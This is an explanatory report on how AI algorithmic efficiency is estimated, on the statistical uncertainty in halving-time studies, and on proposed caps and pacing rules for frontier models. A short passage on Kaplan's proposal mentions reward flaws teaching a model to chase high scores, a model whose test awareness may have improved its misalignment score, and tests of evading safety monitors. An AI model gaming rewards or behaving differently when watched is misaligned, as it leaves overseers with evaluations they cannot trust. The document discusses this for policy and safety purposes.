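# Uncertainty in estimates of AI algorithmic efficiency and what it means for limits on each new model

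## Effective compute, efficiency multipliers and halving times

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in training methods, as opposed to growth in hardware. Better model designs, better data and better division of a budget let a developer reach the same performance with fewer arithmetic operations. Developers have also been adding hardware, so a new model usually gains from both.

This matters for proposals to limit how far each new frontier model may exceed the one before it. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time, and a generation is the step from one of a developer's frontier models to the next. The proposed limits are small, allowing an increase of only a few times per generation. A limit on hardware alone would not count better methods, so a regulator needs a quantity that covers both, called effective compute. Developers can count the operations that go into it,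 but researchers have to estimate how much the better methods contribute, and their estimates have wide error bars.

### Physical compute and pretraining loss

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them as the model processes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Physical compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In their example, an Nvidia A100 processor running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week.

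For a standard language model a simple rule gives the total to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is physical compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which about 3,100 A100 processors could perform in a week at full speed (own arithmetic).

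Researchers usually measure what a model gains from training operations by its pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. A lower loss is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", does the same for every other token and averages the results. A probability of one half contributes 0.69, and a probability of one in twenty contributes 3.0 (own arithmetic). Some authors report the same quantity as log-perplexity.

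Loss is already a research tool, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common metric for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards. However, pretraining loss doesn't reflect post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning and teaches a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, though it can forecast how strong a model will be after its pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the metric misses "at least half the picture", and adds that scores are hard to compare between developers who split text into tokens differently or train on different data.

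### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text, D. The constants E, A, B, α and β come from the fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found faults in the original fit and re-estimated the constants from data reconstructed from a published chart: E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

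With those constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, including a parameter penalty and a data penalty of 0.08 each. Doubling both N and D, which quadruples physical compute, lowers the loss only to about 1.94 (own arithmetic). The curve is so flat at this scale that an error of 0.01 in Chinchilla's loss would shift the compute inferred from it by a factor of about 1.4 (own arithmetic).

The two exponents are nearly equal, so a developer with a larger budget does best to raise N and D in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

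### The efficiency multiplier

If an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 2.5 × 10²³, the new method has an efficiency multiplier of 4. In general, the multiplier is the physical compute the old methods would need to match the new performance, divided by the physical compute the new methods used. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) uses the term "compute-equivalent gain" for this ratio when it describes a single innovation.

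Chinchilla's predecessor, Gopher, is a real example. It had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, so it was too large for its data. Gopher's predicted loss under the Chinchilla scaling law is about 2.00. A model with Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data could have reached that loss with about 46 billion parameters and 0.9 trillion tokens, using 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP instead of Gopher's 5.0 × 10²³. Dividing compute better between parameters and data would therefore have given a multiplier of about 2 on its own (own arithmetic). Ho and colleagues also compared the Chinchilla scaling law with the older rule for dividing compute. They found that the reduction in compute varied with model size and was 2 to 4 times at the scale of the largest models of 2024.

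Such calculations depend on how an old method would perform with frontier-scale compute. Developers have little reason to run it at that scale once a better method exists, so researchers fit a curve to smaller runs and extrapolate, which adds error. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues in this way and found that its predictions got worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs widened.

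The multiplier also depends on how performance is measured. Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute is always relative to a chosen metric. The metric can be loss, a benchmark score, or a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Two metrics can give different multipliers for the same pair of models, since post-training may raise benchmark scores a good deal while leaving pretraining loss unchanged. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute yet, because there was no standard way to measure it.

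### Effective compute and the cap

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency multiplier, relative to a stated reference method. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes it as the increase in scale that would match a given performance without any innovation. When the reference method is the predecessor's own, growth over a generation follows directly:

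growth in effective compute = growth in physical compute × efficiency multiplier

In an early use of the idea, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute grew by a factor of 300,000, which leaves a factor of 25 for better methods (own arithmetic).

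From here on, a cap means a limit on the ratio of a new model's effective compute to its predecessor's. Under a cap of 4x, a developer who doubles the hardware and uses methods with a multiplier of 2 reaches the limit. If the multiplier were 4, the developer could not add any hardware.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a fuller example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its successor with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the successor would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP on the scaling curve of the 2025 methods. The efficiency multiplier is about 3.3, and effective compute has grown tenfold, although physical compute has only tripled.

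Davidson then measures the same progress at the smaller scale. With only 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, the 2026 methods match what the 2025 methods would achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a multiplier of 2.5. The two answers differ because the gain is scale-dependent, with some innovations helping large models more than small ones. The larger figure is the relevant one under a cap because the successor was the larger model. A regulator who multiplied the threefold hardware growth by 2.5 would record 7.5x and miss a quarter of the true growth (own arithmetic). Tests run on small models to save compute can understate growth for the same reason.

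### From a halving time to a multiplier

Many studies report a rate of progress instead of a multiplier. The halving time T is how long better methods take to halve the physical compute needed for a fixed performance. The efficiency multiplier doubles in the same time. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives the simple case in which the compute requirement halves every year, so effective compute doubles every year on unchanged hardware.

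A generation of t months contains t/T halvings, and each one doubles the multiplier M:

M = 2^(t/T)

With a halving time of 8 months, close to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, a 12-month generation contains one and a half halvings and M is about 2.8. Under a 4x cap that leaves room for only 1.4 times the hardware. Other combinations give the following multipliers (own arithmetic):

| Halving time | 3-month generation | 6-month generation | 12-month generation |
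|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 16 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The length of a generation matters as much as the rate, so a multiplier "per generation" means little without the number of months. A longer generation also magnifies errors in the assumed rate. If the true halving time is 6 months and a regulator assumes 8, the assumed multiplier is too low by a factor of 1.2 over a 6-month generation and by a factor of 2 over a 24-month one (own arithmetic).

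### Errors on a logarithmic scale

Equal errors in the halving time produce unequal errors in the multiplier. Over 12 months, a halving time of 8 months gives a multiplier of 2.8. A halving time four months longer gives 2.0, and one four months shorter gives 8.0. Errors in the multiplier are better expressed as "times or divided by" than as "plus or minus". If the true multiplier is 4, estimates of 2 and 8 are both wrong by a factor of 2, and on a logarithmic scale they are equally far from the true value. Logarithms also turn the product of hardware growth and the multiplier into a sum, which makes their errors easy to combine.

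The error factor is one standard error of a multiplier on this scale. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance alone. A multiplier of 3 with an error factor of 1.5 has a one-standard-error range from 2 to 4.5.

A confidence interval is a way to express the same uncertainty at a chosen level. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a study, and a 90% interval from one that would do so in about 90. For the same data, the 95% interval is wider. In the example, it runs from 1.4 to 6.6 and the 90% interval from 1.5 to 5.8, if the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale (own arithmetic). Real intervals can be lopsided even on that scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, brought a gain of 7.2 times, with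 a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7, which extends much further above the estimate than below it, even in logarithms.

An interval accounts for chance variation in the data, assuming that the statistical model is right and the calculation is sound. Besiroglu and colleagues found a large error in one such calculation. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues checked it by bootstrapping. They drew 240 data points at random from their 240, allowing repeats, refitted the law, and did this 4,000 times to see how much the exponent varied. Their 80% interval was about 50 times wider. Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the number of observations, so the published precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had fewer than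 500. The published interval was too narrow because the fitting program had stopped too early.

### An average rate and a single model

A confidence interval for an average rate describes how well researchers know the average, not how far a particular generation of models may lie from it.

Suppose researchers have measured sixteen independent 12-month generations, with a typical multiplier of 2.8 and single generations scattered around it by a factor of 1.5. Averaging all sixteen reduces the error in the typical value to a factor of about 1.1, giving a 95% interval of 2.3 to 3.5. The range that should contain the next single generation's multiplier 95% of the time is 1.2 to 6.4 (own arithmetic). More data would keep narrowing the interval for the average but would barely change the range for the next model.

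Progress in language models seems to be uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone was worth nearly two years of average progress, and they warn that their method cannot give reliable figures for short periods or specific innovations. Between two models, a developer will far exceed the average rate if it finds a comparable innovation and fall short of it if it finds little. A regulator can therefore use a historical rate to choose a sensible cap, but judging whether a given model complies requires measuring that model's own multiplier.

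The measurement has errors too, and whether a cap can work depends on their size. In the earlier example of a developer who doubles the hardware under a 4x cap, suppose a test puts the multiplier at 2 with an error factor of 1.5. The model's measured growth in effective compute is exactly at the cap, but its true growth could be anywhere from 1.8x to 8.9x at 95% confidence (own arithmetic). The regulator could leave a margin between the legal cap and the highest measured value it will accept, but at this level of error the margin would take up most of the allowance. A cap of a few times is useful only if someone can measure the multiplier more precisely than this.

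## The limits that have been used or proposed

The idea of capping growth at a few times per generation comes from safety policies that three AI developers wrote in 2023 and 2024. Each developer promised to retest its models for dangerous abilities once effective compute had risen by a set factor, but the policies did not require it to stop training at that point.

### Company triggers for new tests

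Anthropic set the factor at 4 in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. OpenAI chose 2 for the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind chose 6 for its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also promised new tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning, a form of post-training.

The factor determines how often a company tests. On the way to a hundredfold rise in effective compute, OpenAI would have stopped to test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice (own arithmetic). Testing more often costs more but reduces the chance that a dangerous ability appears between rounds. Anthropic committed to pausing if a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle, but that depended on the test results, so a model with ten times its predecessor's effective compute could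 go ahead if it passed.

All three companies later revised their policies. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the 4x figure but applied it to performance on automated tests in risky domains. It also replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated fine-tuning. OpenAI dropped its multiple in April 2025 and now tests new frontier models and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision also has no fixed multiple and calls for regular testing.

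### The dispute over Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and said it fell below the 4x trigger, so the full set of evaluations was not required. The company also published results from an internal test in which models had to understand an existing codebase and then fix a bug or add a feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for the earlier Claude 3 Opus, and this made some readers doubt the trigger.

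On an online forum, one reader argued that a 4x trigger was too high if a model could nearly double its score without reaching the trigger. The reader wanted Anthropic to commit in advance to reconsidering both the trigger and its prediction method if a model beat the predicted score on a dangerous-capability test by 10% or more.

Another reader questioned the measurement itself, using an example with three models. The compute figures follow from the rule C ≈ 6ND:

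| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Physical compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | N | 20N | 120N² |
| Small model, trained for longer | N/3 | 180N | 360N² |
| Large model | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² |

A developer who builds the three models in order triples physical compute at each step, which stays below 4x, but the large model uses nine times as much as the starting model. The small model performs about as well as the starting model because its extra text only makes up for its smaller number of parameters. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes in the step to the large model.

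A third participant replied that the example counted physical compute, whereas effective compute should depend on performance. By that definition, the small model has made almost no progress, and the next step is far above 4x. The Chinchilla scaling law supports this. If Chinchilla is the starting model, the detour lowers the loss by only about 0.004, equivalent to a 1.1x increase in effective compute. The large model then has about 8 times the effective compute of the small one and would set off the trigger (own arithmetic).

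The reader who built the example replied that people also calculate effective compute another way. They compare two model designs, each trained with its best balance of parameters and text, to get a single efficiency multiplier. They then apply that multiplier to the physical compute of every model of the newer design, whatever that model's own balance. By this method, both steps in the example count as 3x and neither sets off the trigger.

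The same three models can pass or fail depending on the formula, and the participants knew of no detailed account of Anthropic's formula. The choice of formula mattered for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was cheaper to run than Claude 3 Opus, which suggested that it was a smaller model trained on more text for its size.

Even with perfect measurement, a cap that compares each model only with its predecessor lets growth compound. A 4x cap, for example, would permit two 3x increases in a row, or 9x in total. A testing trigger can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one that was fully tested, as Anthropic's 2024 revision does. That doesn't work for a cap, which is meant to allow some growth with each generation, so total growth depends on how often new generations arrive. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data from Anthropic, dates Claude Fable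 5 to June 2026 and Fable 5.1 to August. If updates two months apart counted as generations, a 4x cap would allow growth of about 4,000 times in a year, compared with 4 times if generations were 12 months apart (own arithmetic). A workable cap therefore needs either a minimum interval between generations or a limit on growth per year.

### Limits on research compute

In 2026 the debate moved from when to test models to how fast to develop them. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing", or deliberately slowing, automated AI development. Several concrete proposals followed, which would limit quite different quantities. None would cap the ratio of effective compute between successive models.

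A forecasting group responded to the letter within days. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, has four options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- minimum shares of a company's computing power for particular uses, such as 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results
- a rule that companies may use AI in AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months
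- a ceiling on the risk of existential catastrophe that each company creates, as judged by outside assessors, with 1% a month as an example

The minimum shares would leave 5% of computing power for making models more capable. The group would have regulators track progress with a capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. Efficiency gains would affect the rules only indirectly, after they raised models' scores on the index.

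In November the group published a more detailed version of the compute limit, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It proposed that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities research, which includes training new models. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough by itself and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

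The auditor would work from a log of every computing job, recording who ran it, on which chips, for how long and with what data. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the web edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, concede that the basic version could not withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional measures could keep the auditors' error to about 6% even against such a company. If that means six percentage points of all compute, which is the least favourable reading, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, or 1.4 times as much (own arithmetic).

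Much of the remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which makes the rule easier to apply, but a small experiment can still greatly improve efficiency.

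A limit on research compute is easier to audit than a cap on effective compute, because auditors only have to count processor-hours, while effective compute also depends on an efficiency multiplier that nobody can count. But it doesn't limit the size of the step from one model to the next. A company that keeps research to 15% of its compute may still find a method that makes training ten times more efficient and use it at once. The limit also allows more research compute as companies buy hardware. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3, but a company that doubled its total computing power every year would return to the old level in about two years (own arithmetic).

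### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would limit the models themselves. The essay that proposed loss as a shared metric also proposes "common limits", in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would agree on a level of loss, combined with other measurements, and commit not to go past it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set the next limit.

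Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. Pachocki gave the range as a forecast, not as a proposed limit. OpenAI employees who defended the essay said it was not yet a specific proposal.

A loss limit would automatically account for better pretraining methods. A developer can lower the loss with more hardware or better methods, and the regulator sees the result without separating the two or choosing a reference method. Mowshowitz quotes one commentator who preferred loss to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. But unlike a cap on growth, a loss limit is fixed, so a developer whose model is well above the minimum permitted loss could make a very large jump in a single generation and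 still comply.

Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any shared limit than they are. OpenAI's employees replied that correcting for this is not hard. That seems right for tokens, but the corrected limit still would not cover post-training.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much that omission matters, using reasoning models with public parameters. Among models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of public reasoning models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they do, particularly because a limit would push developers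 to put more effort into post-training.

### Kaplan's three-part alternative

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December that he accepts loss as an early warning but not as the basis for a limit. One reason is that a loss limit could block a weaker model before a stronger one. It would have blocked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, even though it also had a lower capability score.

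Kaplan also expects developers to distort the measure, even without meaning to cheat. As 机器之心 explains, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Each change could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company would give up almost nothing by letting it rise. A capability score is harder to lower, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

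A limit on pretraining alone could also lead developers to train smaller models and then apply much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan suspects that this is less safe, since flaws in the reward can teach a model to pursue high scores. Kaplan cites automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have improved its score.

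*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes the alternative, in which regulators would track three things: a capability score measured after post-training, such as the ECI; direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors; and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Neither Faisal nor 机器之心 reports a numerical ceiling for any of the three.

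### A waiting period

The remaining proposal is a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation on frontier AI. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including a "speed limit" on AI systems improving AI systems. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version.

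In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of the proposal. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably international agreement.

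A waiting period does not require an estimate of efficiency, because an inspector only has to establish when training ended and when research use began. But it does not limit how much stronger the new model may be.

### Which proposals name a number

The proposals differ in whether they specify a number and whether they would detect a gain in efficiency alone. The last column uses the example of a new method that halves the compute needed for pretraining.

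| Proposal | Quantity limited | Number named | Would the new method count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 70% and 25% | No |
| AI Futures Project | Age of models used in AI research | 9 months | No |
| AI Futures Project | Existential risk per company | 1% a month, as an example | Only if assessors think it adds risk |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of compute for capabilities research | 15% | No |
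| Pachocki | Pretraining loss and other measurements | None | Yes, if it lowers the loss |
| Kaplan | Capability score, monitor evasion, research speed-up | None reported | Yes, if it raises the score |
| Amodei | Wait before research use | 60 to 90 days | No |

The proposals that set firm numerical limits apply them to things that are fairly easy to count, such as days or processor-hours, while those that would account for better training methods don't specify a number.

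California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, according to 机器之心, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. All three laws count physical compute and impose safety duties above the threshold without forbidding the model, so none of them caps effective compute. Their thresholds are becoming less effective as methods improve. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and since June it has called for a threshold of 10²⁵.

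### Why test caps of 2x, 4x and 6x

A cap limiting growth to a few times per generation is therefore hypothetical, and its size is undecided. The old triggers of 2x, 4x and 6x effective compute are still the best available starting point, because frontier developers chose them as increases large enough to warrant reassessing a model. That choice doesn't show that growth below any of them is safe.

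The three values would also limit developers quite differently. In the earlier example of a 12-month generation with a multiplier of 2.8, a developer would exceed a 2x cap without adding any hardware. A 4x cap would leave room for 1.4 times the physical compute, and a 6x cap would leave room for 2.1 times (own arithmetic).

Using these numbers as caps requires more accurate measurement than the companies needed when they used them to trigger testing. A company that underestimates growth runs its tests late, and one that overestimates it pays for tests it could have postponed. Under a cap, the same errors would allow a prohibited model or block a lawful one.

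## Statistical estimates from published language-model results

To choose a cap, a regulator needs to know how fast efficiency multipliers usually grow. The most widely cited estimate is that better methods halve the compute needed for a given language-model performance about every eight months. Ho and colleagues made this estimate in 2024 using published results from 2012 to 2023, without training any models. They used regression, a statistical technique for estimating how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome, to separate the effect of larger models from that of newer methods.

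### The method's origin in image recognition

An older approach fixes one level of performance and measures how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown chose the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and rebuilt later designs to measure how much compute they needed to match it. The compute required had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

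In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu showed that the halving time depends strongly on the chosen accuracy level. On their data it was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.67 months for 88%. An early design can reach an easy target with more compute, so newer methods seem to save little, but it may never reach a hard target however much compute it gets, which makes the saving look enormous.

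Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted a single equation to 124 models tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. In the equation, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, both of which can grow with a bigger budget or over time. They estimated the halving time at 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months.

The data barely supported an equation of this complexity. Several quite different sets of coefficients fitted about equally well, and in 2% to 5% of the bootstrap samples the fit jumped from one set to another. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a constant rate of progress, because they had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year. The steady halving time is therefore an assumption of the method, and Ho and colleagues made the same assumption for language models.

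### The data and the equation

Ho and colleagues gathered about 410 models from 226 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The tests measure how well a model predicts text in three standard collections: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which come from Wikipedia, and the older Penn Treebank. About 231 models were usable, meaning that their loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data were all known.

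They excluded models that look up text while running and models that learned from another model's outputs, because these probably follow different scaling laws. They also kept at most three models from any one paper, because models by the same team share many methods and so are not independent evidence.

Most of the models were small. Of those with known training compute, about 80% used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The top of that range is one ten-thousandth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's law (own arithmetic).

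The equation starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and replaces the number of parameters and the amount of data with effective quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D t)

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If g_N is 0.1, a model published one year later behaves as if it had about 11% more parameters (own arithmetic). Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives:

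L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−αg_N t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−βg_D t)

The regression estimates the exponents α and β from differences in size between models, and the products αg_N and βg_D from differences in date. Dividing each product by its exponent gives the growth rates g_N and g_D, so an exponent that is too small makes progress look too fast. Ho and colleagues set E, the lowest achievable loss, to zero in their preferred version because their data could not determine it.

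### From two growth rates to one halving time

Physical compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is:

C_eff = 6 × N_eff × D_eff = 6ND × e^((g_N + g_D)t)

The growth rate of effective compute due to better methods is therefore the sum of the two rates, g_C = g_N + g_D. Anything that grows at a rate g doubles in a time T = ln 2/g, which means that g = ln 2/T. Substituting this for all three rates and cancelling ln 2 gives:

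1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

T_C = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^−1

T_N and T_D are the doubling times of parameter efficiency and data efficiency, and T_C is the halving time of the compute requirement. If parameter efficiency doubles every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, the compute requirement halves every 8 months (own arithmetic).

The coefficients in the first version of the study imply a T_N of about 140 months and a T_D of about 9 months, which combine to 8.7 months (own arithmetic). Nearly all the measured progress would then come from better use of data. But this split is very uncertain, and the data constrain the total much better than either part. Neither time coefficient differed significantly from zero, and resamples that gave a high value for one tended to give a low value for the other.

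The formula does not account for how a developer divides compute between parameters and data. To check whether this matters, Ho and colleagues calculated how much the loss would fall if a developer doubled the compute and divided it in the best way, and then how long better methods would take to reduce the loss by the same amount. They got 8.6 months, almost the same as the 8.4 months from the formula.

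### Choosing among 90 specifications

Theory doesn't determine how time should enter the equation. Progress might affect only parameters or only data, it might differ between test collections, or it might change the exponents. Ho and colleagues wrote 15 equations covering such possibilities. They tried each with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients, which makes the equation less likely to fit noise, giving about 90 specifications.

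They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means removing one language model from the data, fitting the equation to the rest, predicting the missing model's loss, and repeating this for every model. In the first version, the preferred equation had an average squared error of 0.049. The same equation without any progress over time had an error of at least 0.063. This is good evidence that newer models outperformed older ones of the same size, but it doesn't establish how fast they improved, because equations with quite different rates of progress predicted loss almost equally well.

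The preferred equation has separate constants A and B for each test collection and a single rate of progress for all three. An alternative with a separate rate for each collection had a very slightly lower error, 0.0485 against 0.0486. Ho and colleagues chose the simpler equation because it has two fewer coefficients and gives a single answer. They kept it in the later version of the study, although the gap had grown, with an error of 0.042 for the alternative and 0.048 for the simpler equation.

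The confidence intervals come from bootstrapping with 100 resamples. Each end of a 95% interval is rough because it depends on only the two or three most extreme results (own arithmetic).

### Two versions of the result

The study appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and then in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later that year. The numbers changed in between. All of them are in months:

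| Version and interval | Preferred equation | Several equations combined |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 95% | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) |
| NeurIPS, 90% | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |
| NeurIPS, 95% | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of "around 2 to 22 months" in the abstract of their NeurIPS paper, but they label 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval in the main text. The 90% label is almost certainly right, because an appendix repeats it and a footnote gives a wider range, 0.9 to 24.6 months, for the same estimate. The footnote does not state a level, but its range for the preferred equation nearly matches one that another table gives at 95%.

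Ho and colleagues attribute the revision to correcting errors in the data and changing how they combined equations. The preprint pooled the ten best specifications, several of which were the same equation with a different penalty. The later version uses each equation only once, which better represents the disagreement between the equations.

The estimate for the preferred equation is less precise in the NeurIPS version than in the preprint. At 95%, the slow end of the interval is 3.2 times the fast end in the preprint and 6.2 times in the NeurIPS version. For the combined equations, the ratio rises from 12 to 27 (own arithmetic). The headline intervals for the preferred equation, 4.5 to 14.3 in the preprint and 3.3 to 11.3 in the NeurIPS version, look similarly precise only because the second is a 90% interval.

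Some publications still use the older, narrower interval. Epoch AI's summary of the study gives 5 to 14 months, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses 8.4 months with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The difference matters most at the fast end of the range, because the corrected 95% interval extends down to 2.4 months and a cap is hardest to keep to when progress is fast.

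Ho and colleagues doubt the fastest values and say they include them for transparency. A halving time of 1.7 months would mean that efficiency grows more than 100-fold a year, and one of 0.9 months would mean about 10,000-fold (own arithmetic). Values near the fast end are therefore less believable than the interval alone suggests, but the study gives no principled cutoff for excluding them.

The study also includes a simpler check, which tracks the compute needed to match one well-known model. In the preprint, that compute halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2, 6.9 for Gopher and 14.9 for Megatron-LM. The NeurIPS version gives 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 for ALiBi. Although the regression's estimated halving time became shorter in the revision, both of these figures are longer than the upper end of the preferred equation's 90% interval. Each depends on a handful of models and on the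 chosen level of performance, so they can't overturn the regression, but they give little support to its shorter halving times.

### Sampling noise and the choice of equation

The interval for the preferred equation covers only sampling noise, the chance variation in which models the researchers found. The interval for the combined equations also covers disagreement about the form of the equation, and is about twice as wide on a logarithmic scale (own arithmetic). More data would reduce the sampling noise, but would help researchers choose between equations only if it came from models for which the equations make different predictions.

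Ho and colleagues also varied the preferred equation in several ways. The table gives halving times in months. The preprint intervals are at 95%, and those in the last column are at the level stated.

| Change to the preferred equation | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3), 90% |
| Allow for similarity between models from one paper | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9), 90% |
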